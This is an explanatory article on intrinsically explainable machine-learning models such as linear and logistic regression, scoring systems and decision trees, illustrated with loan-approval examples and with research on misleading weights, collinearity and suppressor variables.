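# Intrinsic explainability: decision boundaries, simple models and the difficulty of extending them to deep networks

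## What it means for a model to be explainable by its own structure

A machine learning model is intrinsically explainable if a person can understand it by examining the model itself, without a second tool to interpret it. Linear regression, logistic regression and small decision trees are the usual examples. Large neural networks, such as those behind modern image recognition and chatbots, are the usual counterexample. Intrinsic explainability matters most in fields such as lending, medicine and criminal justice, where a model's output affects people and someone has to answer for it. Researchers mostly agree on the easy cases, but they disagree about how large a model can grow before it stops being intrinsically explainable and whether explainability is a yes-or-no property.

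Authors define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly, and "explainable" for opaque models that come with a separate explanation. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to what physicists already know. Outside such careful definitions the words are synonyms, and Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler observe that physicists often use them interchangeably.

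### A loan example

Suppose a bank wants a rule for approving or refusing loans. For each past borrower it knows the monthly income, the monthly payments on existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. Each measurement that goes into a model is a feature, and the number of features is the dimension of the problem, which here is two. A model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", is a classifier. A very simple one computes a score, with both amounts in thousands of euros:

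score = 1 × income − 2 × debt payments − 1

The answer is "approve" if the score is above zero and "refuse" otherwise. The numbers 1, −2 and −1 are the model's parameters, and the first two are also called weights because they each multiply a feature. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the answers fit the bank's past records as well as possible. The parameters then stay fixed. An applicant who earns 3,000 euros and pays 500 on debts scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer is "approve". Another applicant with the same income who pays 1,200 scores 3 − 2.4 − 1 = −0.4, so the answer is "refuse".

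A plot of the two features, with debt payments on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis, shows each possible applicant as a point. The whole plane is the input space. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line, which starts at an income of 1,000 for someone without debts and passes through 3,000 for someone who pays 1,000 a month. The model approves applicants above the line and rejects those below it. This line is the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to the other.

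A person can understand this classifier by looking at the drawing. The second applicant's point lies a little below the line, and anyone can see which changes to the features would move it across. A drawing can show a boundary of any shape, because a computer can run even a very complicated model on a fine grid of points and colour each one by the model's prediction. But this only works with a few features. With three, the line becomes a plane, which can still be drawn. With four or more, a flat boundary is a hyperplane, which nobody can draw.

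The other way to understand the classifier is to read the weight it gives each feature. Every extra 1,000 euros of income adds one point, wherever the applicant starts, and every extra 1,000 of debt payments takes two away. The refused applicant therefore needs either a little over 400 euros more income or a little over 200 less in payments. This method requires no drawing, and a tenth feature only adds a tenth weight to the list, but it needs a formula in which the features count separately, which many models lack. The drawing and the weights give the same account of the loan classifier but not of larger models, and much of the disagreement over which models are explainable arises because authors differ on which of the two they mean.

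Post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for the answers of a model that was trained without regard to readability. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles the values of one feature among all the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Other methods fit a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around a single decision. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that these methods are attractive because they work on opaque models without reducing predictive performance. Their weakness is that the explanation is separate from the computation and may not match it. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) define a method as intrinsic if the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The loan weights meet this test because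 changing −2 to −3 would make some applicants lose their loans. A permutation score does not meet it, because no step of the model depends on the score.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He proposed splitting the idea into parts and having researchers specify which part each claim is about. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, which all concern how a model works rather than what a post hoc method can add.

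Simulatability is a property of the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the answer in a reasonable time. The loan classifier easily meets this standard, as does a sparse linear model, in which training has set most of the weights to zero. Lipton notes that a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can be far larger than any one path through it. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endpoints, but classifying a single applicant takes only ten questions, so a person could follow each decision without understanding the whole tree.

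Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have a meaning that a person can put into words. Lipton's example is a node of a medical decision tree that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The features must therefore be understandable as well as the model, which rules out anonymous or heavily processed inputs. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "model interpretability" for the structure and "variable interpretability" for the inputs. A loan officer can understand a cut-off at an income of 2,000 euros, but not one at 0.37 on a mathematical blend of forty account statistics, however small the tree is.

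Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, the shape of the error surface is understood, and training provably converges to a single solution, even on new datasets. Lipton wrote that deep networks had no such guarantee, because their training procedures worked but nobody could be sure in advance that they would work on a new problem. A linear model keeps this kind of transparency at any size, even when it is too large for a person to read. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

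He then concludes that neither linear models nor rule lists nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. His argument is based on simulatability. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to simulate a model, but human capacity is so limited that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and models of every class can grow past any such limit. A large enough linear model or a deep enough tree may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network.

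A linear classifier of e-mails that uses the counts of 10,000 different words has 10,001 parameters. A neural network with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output has thirteen: six weights into the middle units, three weights out of them, and four constants. A person can work through the network by hand in a few minutes, but working through the linear model would take far too long for an e-mail that uses most of its vocabulary. The linear model is still more decomposable, because each of its 10,000 weights is the amount by which one more occurrence of a word changes the score, while the network's thirteen parameters have no obvious meaning individually.

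Lipton accepts this kind of reversal, which is why he thinks the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep ones is neither simply true nor simply false. He also points out that deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, whose meaning is clear. To match their accuracy, linear models often need heavily engineered features, and so lose decomposability at the input. His argument is a reason not to assume a model is interpretable because of its class, but it does not challenge the claim that a particular small model, such as the loan classifier, is transparent in all three ways.

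### Which models make the list

Surveys of the field list models by class. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) names six classes that are explainable by design and includes limits in its descriptions of them.

| Model | How it reaches an answer | What reduces its readability, according to Baker and Xiang |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fits a line or flat surface to the data | Many variables |
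| Generalised additive model | Adds up one separately drawn curve per feature | Many variables |
| Logistic regression | Fits an S-shaped curve and cuts it at a threshold | Many variables, or more than two classes |
| Decision tree | Follows a series of questions to an endpoint | Combining many trees into one model |
| k-nearest neighbour | Looks up the k most similar known cases | A large k |
| Support vector machine | Separates the classes with a line, plane or hyperplane | More than three features |

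Every entry on the list comes with a size condition, so a person can understand these models as long as they stay small. This makes the list closer to Lipton's position than its heading suggests.

The last row, support vector machines, is the contested one. Baker and Xiang acknowledge that most authors leave these models out because they are hard to visualise or explain when the inputs have many dimensions, but reply that the same is true of linear regression, which everyone includes. With up to three features, they point out, one can show a user the clusters of cases and the line or plane between them, and some researchers have compressed complex data into three dimensions to do this.

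The reply is right that no one can plot a regression on twelve variables any more than a support vector machine on twelve. But the regression can still be read without a plot, because each of its twelve weights describes the effect of one variable. A support vector machine with a flat boundary has such weights too, so to be consistent, it should also count as explainable well beyond three features. In the compressed version, the three new axes are usually mixtures of the original features, and even a clear plot fails Lipton's test of decomposability if its axes mean nothing.

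### Rudin's domain-specific definition

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the best-known advocate of readable models, defines them without reference to any list. Interpretability depends on the domain, she argues, so there can be no all-purpose definition. In general an interpretable model is one whose form obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or that reflect knowledge of the subject: the estimated risk may only rise with the number of missed payments, say, or the model may use only a handful of features. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem. Training should look for the model with the smallest value of

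average loss + C × interpretability penalty

among the models that satisfy any hard constraints. The loss measures the model's errors, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the user would trade for readability. If the loss is the error rate, the penalty is the number of features and C is 0.01, then a further feature earns its place only by cutting the error rate by more than one percentage point.

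The choice of penalty depends on the domain. When the data are tables of meaningful measurements, a model that uses few features is usually readable. This does not hold for photographs, and Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. The definition is almost too flexible, because it leaves the hard question of which constraints help which people to be settled case by case. Rudin and colleagues also concede that a model can meet the constraints and still not be readable enough to use.

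Rudin also holds that a model should supply its own explanation, and that this explanation should be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes. She argues that post hoc explanations cannot be entirely faithful. If an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the opaque one. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten.

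Even close agreement can mislead, and Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts in the United States use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in can imitate the scores by way of race even if COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the formula is secret. Rudin sets beside it a list of three rules that a computer learned from similar data. One of them predicts an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. When that rule applies, it is both the computation and the reason. (Rudin also holds that such models need not be less accurate, a separate dispute.)

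Her argument from imperfect agreement is strongest against explanations that approximate a whole model. A statement about a single decision can be much shorter than the model and still exactly true. For example, "With debt payments of 1,200 euros, this applicant needed an income above 3,400" is faithful to the loan classifier whatever method produced it. Built-in explanations, meanwhile, are not guaranteed to be faithful. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) cites attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word of its input. These weights are part of the model's computation, and researchers offered them as explanations, but a series of later papers criticised those explanations as unfaithful.

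### More than one way of being readable

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz asks what linear models and decision trees have in common that makes people call both interpretable. He first limits the question to how well a person can grasp the function a trained model computes, leaving aside what people can learn about the world from the model.

Separating an understanding of the model from an understanding of the world answers a common worry that a model's weights can mislead. Lipton warns that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, an accurate model may put weight on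 age to correct for that variation. Someone who concludes from the weight that age and the disease are related is wrong about the disease, even though they have read the model correctly. Räz grants that such problems are real, but they are no reason to call the function itself obscure.

Räz finds two kinds of readability. People understand a linear model through its formula. The same change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so whoever knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. They understand a tree through the way it divides the input space into regions. Since behaviour in one region implies nothing about behaviour in the next, a reader has to start with the whole division and work down. No convenient mathematical property covers both kinds of model, because the function a small tree computes is in general neither linear nor continuous. The only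 functions the two families share are constants, which give every input the same answer. Räz also rejects the requirement that a readable model be one that can be drawn, since it is implausible that a linear model becomes wholly unreadable just because it has too many variables to plot.

Räz disagrees with Lipton that the variety of meanings is a sign that the term is ill-defined. He compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still tell whether a given proof works. In the preprint of his paper, *ML Interpretability* (2022), he names four things that make a model harder to read, which are a larger number of features, a larger model, more irregular effects of single features, and interaction between features, so that the effect of one depends on the values of others. He doubts that these combine into one score. A small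 tree involves a good deal of interaction, because each question applies only after certain answers to the earlier ones, but people can still read it. It can stay readable even with hundreds of features, since a reader can ignore those the tree doesn't use. Deep networks do badly on all four counts. They typically take in very many features and have very many parameters, and the effect of any one feature is irregular and depends on the others.

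## Linear and logistic regression: what the weights say

Linear regression and logistic regression both start from a weighted sum. For features x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_d, with one weight each and a constant b, the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

or w·x + b for short. Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house, and z is the prediction. Training picks the weights with the smallest average squared error on the known cases. Logistic regression predicts the probability that a case belongs to a class, so it has to squeeze z, which can be any number, into the range from 0 to 1:

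p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive score gives a probability near 1, and a large negative score gives one near 0. Training picks the weights that make the labels in the data most probable.

### The boundary and the odds

A logistic regression becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold, usually one half. The probability is one half only when e^(−z) = 1, which means z = 0, so the decision boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. A bank that wants at least an 80% chance of repayment would put the boundary at z = 1.39 instead, which shifts it without rotating it.

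The weights also give the distance from any point to the boundary. If u and v are two points on the boundary, then w·u + b and w·v + b are both zero, and subtracting one from the other leaves w·(u − v) = 0. So the weights, drawn as an arrow, are perpendicular to the boundary. The length of the arrow is ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²), and a step of length t along it changes the score by t‖w‖. A point therefore lies at a distance of

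|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

from the boundary. The formula holds in any number of dimensions, including those in which nobody can plot the boundary.

The loan classifier from the previous section has weights of 1 on income and −2 on debt payments and a constant of −1, with amounts in thousands of euros. Its arrow has length √5, or 2.24. If p stands for the probability of repayment, the model gives these results:

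| Applicant | Income | Payments | Score z | Odds of repayment | Probability | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3,000 | 500 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Refused | 3,000 | 1,200 | −0.4 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.18 |
| Refused, with 1,000 more income | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 65% | 0.27 |
| High earner | 6,000 | 500 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 1.79 |
| High earner, with 1,000 more income | 7,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 148.4 | 99.3% | 2.24 |

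The shortest way across the boundary for the refused applicant runs along the arrow: 80 euros more income and 160 euros less in payments.

The odds are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, p/(1 − p), which equals e^z. Adding one unit to a feature adds its weight to z and so multiplies the odds by e raised to that weight. Another 1,000 euros of income multiplies the odds by 2.72 for both the refused applicant and the high earner, and another 1,000 of payments multiplies them by 0.14. The effect on the probability varies, and the same raise adds 24 percentage points for the refused applicant but only one for the high earner. Odds ratios give one number per feature, though the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* acknowledges that they take some getting used to.

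Weights depend on units. If the bank recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the weight on income would fall from 1 to 0.001, but the model's predictions would not change. Analysts therefore often rescale every feature to a standard deviation of one before comparing weights. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for modelling genetic sequences, does this in a ten-feature linear model and then shows how much each feature contributes in each case, which is the weight times the feature's deviation from its average. If the average loan applicant earns 2,800 euros and pays 600, the average score is 0.6. Relative to that average, the refused applicant gains 0.2 for income and loses 1.2 for payments, which gives −0.4. These two contributions account for the whole difference from the average score, and the payments are the reason for the refusal.

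Changing a feature by a given amount always changes a linear model's score by the same amount, so the model cannot represent a threshold or an effect that reverses. Generalised additive models can represent both. A linear model can represent an interaction only if someone adds it as an extra feature. Within these limits, practitioners still take the weights at face value. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models that predict surgical outcomes, describes feature importance as directly inferred from the coefficients or odds ratios, but cautions that a wide confidence interval can make a single estimate misleading.

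### Adding features

A spam filter might use 10,000 word counts as features and receive an e-mail that contains 400 of those words once each. If 210 of them add 0.1 to the score, the other 190 subtract 0.1, and the constant is zero, the score is 2 and the probability of spam is 88%. Each weight is easy to read, but no short list of words explains the result. Deleting any ten of the words that raise the score lowers it to 1, and the filter still classifies the e-mail as spam. It takes 21 such deletions to change the classification, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose them. Someone who asks why the filter blocked the message can therefore get either a list of 400 small numbers or an arbitrary selection from it.

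Correlated features cause trouble even when there are only two of them. Suppose a bank records income from payslips and again from tax returns, and the two figures always agree. Weights of 1 and 0, of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 4 and −3 then give every applicant the same score. In practice such features agree almost perfectly rather than perfectly, so training does arrive at one answer, but small accidents in the data decide which. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analyse the two-feature case. With all variables rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one, let r be the correlation between the features, and R₁ and R₂ their correlations with the target. The weights are then

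w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²)

| r | R₁ | R₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

When features are uncorrelated, each weight equals the feature's correlation with the target, as *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) points out. When the two features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the second weight turns negative, although the second feature rises with the target. Changing each of the target correlations R₁ and R₂ by 0.02, as a new sample easily could, halves the first weight and makes the second positive again. The predictions barely change, because moving weight from one feature to the other changes the score only in proportion to the difference between their values, which is close to zero in nearly every case.

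Sharma and colleagues found the same behaviour in real data. They predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features, most of them different averages and spreads of the same eight properties of the chemical elements. When they fitted the model to 500 resampled sets of 810 materials, the weights varied between fits by at least their average size. With 16,200 materials the weights were stable, and the model explained about 74% of the variance in both the training and the test data. But the weights made no physical sense, because the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean atomic mass, which are nearly the same quantity, had weights of opposite sign.

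The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), is the multiple by which a feature's correlation with the other features increases the variance of its weight. R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict, and a common rule of thumb treats a factor above 10 as severe. Sharma and colleagues found a factor of about 10,000 for one average of the atomic radius, which also had one of the largest weights in the model. High factors also occur in small models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a logistic regression with only four features to predict whether training data will produce misaligned behaviour in a language model. One feature has a weight of −0.79 and a factor of 16, and another has a weight of −0.19 and a factor of 1.2. The first weight is about four times the size of the second, but the evidence that it differs from zero is slightly weaker in the standard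 significance test.

The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights and so discourages large weights that cancel each other out. It removed most of the sign changes in the superconductor model. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the strength of the penalty while the accuracy stays nearly the same. The analyst then has several models that are about equally accurate but explain the predictions differently, and cannot use the data to choose between them.

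When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly. This is often the case in genetic studies, which may have thousands of genes and perhaps a hundred patients. For example, suppose a model with three features and no constant is trained on two examples. The first has features (1, 0, 1) and target 1, and the second has features (0, 1, 1) and target 0. The weights (1, 0, 0) fit both exactly and suggest that only the first feature matters. The weights (0, −1, 1) also fit both exactly, but suggest that the first feature is the only one that doesn't matter. Any vector of the form (1 − t, −t, t) fits too. For a new case with features (1, 1, 0), the first set of weights predicts 1 and the second predicts −1. A very light ridge penalty would select (⅔, −⅓, ⅓), but only because that is the shortest vector that fits. This also limits what Lipton called algorithmic transparency,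 because training a linear model leads to a single solution only if the data determine one or a penalty selects one.

### A weight is not an association

Even with two features and plenty of data, a weight does not measure how a feature is related to the outcome. Lipton's example of flu vaccination, whose weight can change sign with the choice of the other features, is easy to reproduce with invented figures. Suppose that vaccination halves the odds of catching flu at every age, but that old people are both more likely to catch it and far more likely to be vaccinated:

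| Group | People | Flu cases | Odds of flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 900 | 100 | 0.125 |
| Old, unvaccinated | 100 | 20 | 0.250 |
| Young, vaccinated | 98 | 2 | 0.021 |
| Young, unvaccinated | 900 | 36 | 0.042 |

In the data, 102 of 998 vaccinated people had flu, compared with 56 of 1,000 unvaccinated people. A logistic regression on vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.65, which multiplies the odds of flu by 1.9. Adding age to the model changes that weight to −0.69, which halves the odds. Both models are small enough to check by hand, and both weights correctly describe what their model computes.

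Here the fuller model is the one that gives the medically sensible weight. It would be convenient if adding features always had this effect, but it can also give a large weight to a feature with no relation to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a brain recording with two channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up the disturbance alone:

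x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Suppose the signal is 1 while a person performs a task and 0 at rest. If the heartbeat contributes 2 during the task and 5 at rest, the two channels read 3 and 2 during the task, and both read 5 at rest. The first channel is misleading by itself because it is higher at rest. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives 1 during the task and 0 at rest, which is the signal. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, so the second channel gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains no information about the task. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

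The channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in the first channel, whose correlation with the label is 0.83, while the second channel's is 0.04. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used weights like these to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Non-zero weights on two channels establish only that at least one of them contains the signal.

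Suppressors also turn up in ordinary medical measurements. Age plays this part in the blood-pressure example from the previous section, and sex does in a case from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), where men and women have different normal levels of a disease marker. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a blood glucose test for diabetes before which some patients have eaten breakfast. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. From these figures one can work out the best possible model exactly, and it is a logistic regression:

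z = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates − 43.7

A patient with a glucose reading of 130 almost certainly has diabetes if they have eaten nothing, but the probability is only 21% if they have eaten 60 units of carbohydrate, because the breakfast explains most of the rise. The negative weight on carbohydrate is therefore right for diagnosis, but it does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

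The same reasoning applies to audits for discrimination. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using sex to predict performance, or removing from another feature a sex difference unrelated to performance. An auditor would judge these cases very differently, but the weight alone cannot distinguish them. It also cannot show whether changing a feature would change anything in the world. Eating more before the test would lower the score for a given glucose reading, but it would also raise the reading.

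*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the coefficients of a linear or logistic model are a valid measure of importance if the model's assumptions hold, because unimportant features then get a coefficient of zero. It treats high dimension and collinearity as estimation problems. Much of the conflict over whether weights measure importance disappears if we distinguish marginal from conditional relevance, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) do in *Null importance*. A feature is marginally relevant if it tells us something about the outcome by itself, and conditionally relevant if it adds something to what the other features already tell us. Breakfast is only conditionally relevant, so its weight of −0.16 is reasonable as a measure of conditional relevance, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of marginal relevance.

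A weight of zero can mislead too. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent coin tosses and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Neither toss alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. The best linear model gives both a weight of zero because it can only add up the features, and the pattern is not a sum. So even the conditional reading is safe only if the model can represent the true relationship.

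Checks for collinearity do not reliably find suppressors. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) discusses the risk of a reversed sign in an analysis whose variance inflation factor was only 1.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two features. By the formula above, if one feature has a correlation of 0.10 with the target and the other has a correlation of 0.50, the first gets a negative weight, because 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.50 = −0.05. Decorrelating the features before training does not reliably solve the problem either. Of the methods that *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyses on a two-feature suppressor problem, only one removes the suppressor's influence.

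Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed leaving the model alone and reading something other than its weights. For each feature they compute an activation pattern, which for a single output is

a_i = Cov(x_i, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's output. In the heartbeat example the output equals the signal s. The first channel varies with it one for one and gets a pattern of 1, while the second is unrelated to it and gets 0. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended the method to generalised additive models, which have the same problem. Applying it to hospital records, Clark and colleagues found a feature that did not predict death by itself but that the model used, and another that did predict death somewhat but that the model used in the opposite direction. The activation pattern is a post hoc explanation, however, and looks at one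 feature at a time. It shows which features vary with the output, while only the weights show how the model computes that output. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the data needs both lists, even for a model with two features.

### Fewer features and rounder numbers

If long lists of weights are hard to read, an obvious repair is to train the model to use fewer of them. The lasso does this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights:

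½ × average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

With uncorrelated, rescaled features, the lasso moves each weight towards zero by λ and sets any weight smaller than λ to exactly zero. If the ordinary weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04 and λ is 0.1, the lasso gives 0.50, 0.20, 0 and 0. A ridge penalty would shrink all four by the same proportion and remove none. In the example with three features and two training cases, a light lasso penalty gives (1, 0, 0), the only perfect fit that uses a single feature.

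Which features the lasso keeps can depend on chance differences between samples. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the target, the lasso with λ = 0.1 keeps the first at a weight of 0.50 and drops the second. In another sample from the same population, the two correlations with the target might be reversed, and the lasso would then keep the second and drop the first. The two models make almost the same predictions, but a scientist would report a different cause from each. Knockoffs, which compare each feature's lasso weight with the weight of an artificial copy, limit the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features, but they don't make near-duplicates easier to tell apart.

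Selecting features also doesn't help when the signal is spread across many of them. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.03 with the target. Each explains 0.09% of the variance, so together they explain 90%, but any ten of them explain only 0.9%. A lasso penalty strong enough to leave a short list would remove most of the model's predictive power. A short list can also still contain suppressors. The lasso will keep a heartbeat channel if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, and Haufe and colleagues note that sparsity alone does not guarantee that a feature with a non-zero weight is informative. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that selecting features is the most promising way to keep linear models readable in physics, though they leave open which selection method works best.

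Scoring systems simplify the numbers as well as the list. They replace measurements with a few yes-or-no conditions and weights with small whole numbers, so that a person can add up the points without a calculator. A bank might fit a logistic regression for the risk of default, divide the weights by 0.5 and round them:

| Condition | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One or two late payments | 0.96 | 2 |
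| Three or more late payments | 2.10 | 4 |
| Debt ratio above 40% | 1.40 | 3 |
| Accounts less than two years old on average | 0.55 | 1 |

Each point multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65. An applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 45% and old accounts has five points. If the bank refuses loans at five points or more, it can state the decision and the reasons for it in one line. But someone with a debt ratio of 41% gets three more points than someone with 39%, although their finances are practically the same. And rounding works only if a few weights are large. A thousand weights of 0.03 would all round to zero on this scale, and on a scale fine enough to keep them, nobody could add up the points.

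According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression on features such as ranges of debt ratio and numbers of late payments, and gives interpretability as a reason. He adds that borrowers can manipulate several of these features. For example, a borrower can improve their debt ratio, and therefore their score, by requesting a higher credit limit and spending no more than before, even though they are no better able to repay.

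## Decision trees: what the paths say

A decision tree consists of tests instead of weights. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and the result determines which test comes next, until the case reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the answer. Training chooses the feature and threshold for every test.

### Growing a tree

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 repaid. To find the first test, the training algorithm tries every feature with every threshold and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that repaid. It is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if exactly half repaid. All 100 borrowers together have an impurity of 0.48. For each feature, the best threshold gives the following result, where the last column weights the two groups by their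 size:

| Threshold | Up to the threshold | Above it | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments of 1,000 | 55 of 70 repaid | 5 of 30 repaid | 0.319 |
| Income of 1,500 | 3 of 25 repaid | 57 of 75 repaid | 0.326 |

The algorithm therefore starts with payments. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups, and continues until the groups are pure, too small to split, or no longer improve much. Here it adds one income test to each group and stops with four leaves:

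| Path | Past borrowers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Payments up to 1,000 and income up to 1,500 | 3 of 15 repaid | Refuse |
| Payments up to 1,000 and income above 1,500 | 52 of 55 repaid | Approve |
| Payments above 1,000 and income up to 4,000 | 1 of 25 repaid | Refuse |
| Payments above 1,000 and income above 4,000 | 4 of 5 repaid | Approve |

Each path from the first test to a leaf reads as a rule. The applicant from the earlier sections who earns 3,000 euros and pays 1,200 on debts is refused again, this time because the payments are above 1,000 and the income is not above 4,000. The table also shows that paying 200 euros less or earning over 1,000 more would help.

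In a plot of the two features, every leaf is a box. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) describes the path to a leaf as a set of upper and lower bounds plus an answer. Passing the test "payments up to 1,000" sets an upper bound on payments, and failing it sets a lower bound. If a path tests the same feature several times, only the tightest bounds count, so even a long path reduces to at most two bounds per numerical feature. The order of the tests doesn't affect the box.

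The decision boundary runs along the sides of the boxes, so it has only horizontal and vertical pieces. The required income can therefore jump abruptly. Someone who pays 1,000 euros a month needs an income above 1,500, but someone who pays 1,001 needs an income above 4,000.

### One path and the whole tree

A tree of depth d has at most d tests on any path and up to 2^d leaves, so a tree of depth six can have 64. The depth limits the length of the explanation for one prediction, while the number of leaves is the number of rules in the whole model. Lipton pointed out this difference in size.

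Real trees are usually lopsided and have far fewer leaves than the maximum for their depth. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trained trees with two different programs on dozens of public data sets. On a letter-recognition data set with 16 features, the program without a depth limit produced a tree of depth 46 with 2,429 leaves, which classified 68% of test cases correctly. The other program, limited to six tests per path, produced a tree with all 64 possible leaves, which classified 58% correctly. A person could not take in either tree as a whole, but each answer from the 64-leaf tree can still be explained by at most six conditions.

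### Diagonal boundaries

The loan classifier from the first section approves anyone whose income exceeds 1,000 euros plus twice their payments. Its boundary is a slanted line, which a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate with steps.

The simplest case is a square with sides of length 1, in which the correct answer depends on whether y is greater than x. The boundary is the diagonal. A tree can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and then, within each strip, compare y with the height of the diagonal at the middle of the strip. That takes two leaves per strip, or 2k in total. In each strip the tree misclassifies two small triangles between the step and the diagonal. Their short sides have length 1/(2k), so each has an area of 1/(8k²), and all the triangles in the k strips add up to

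k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

| Strips | Leaves | Share of the square misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

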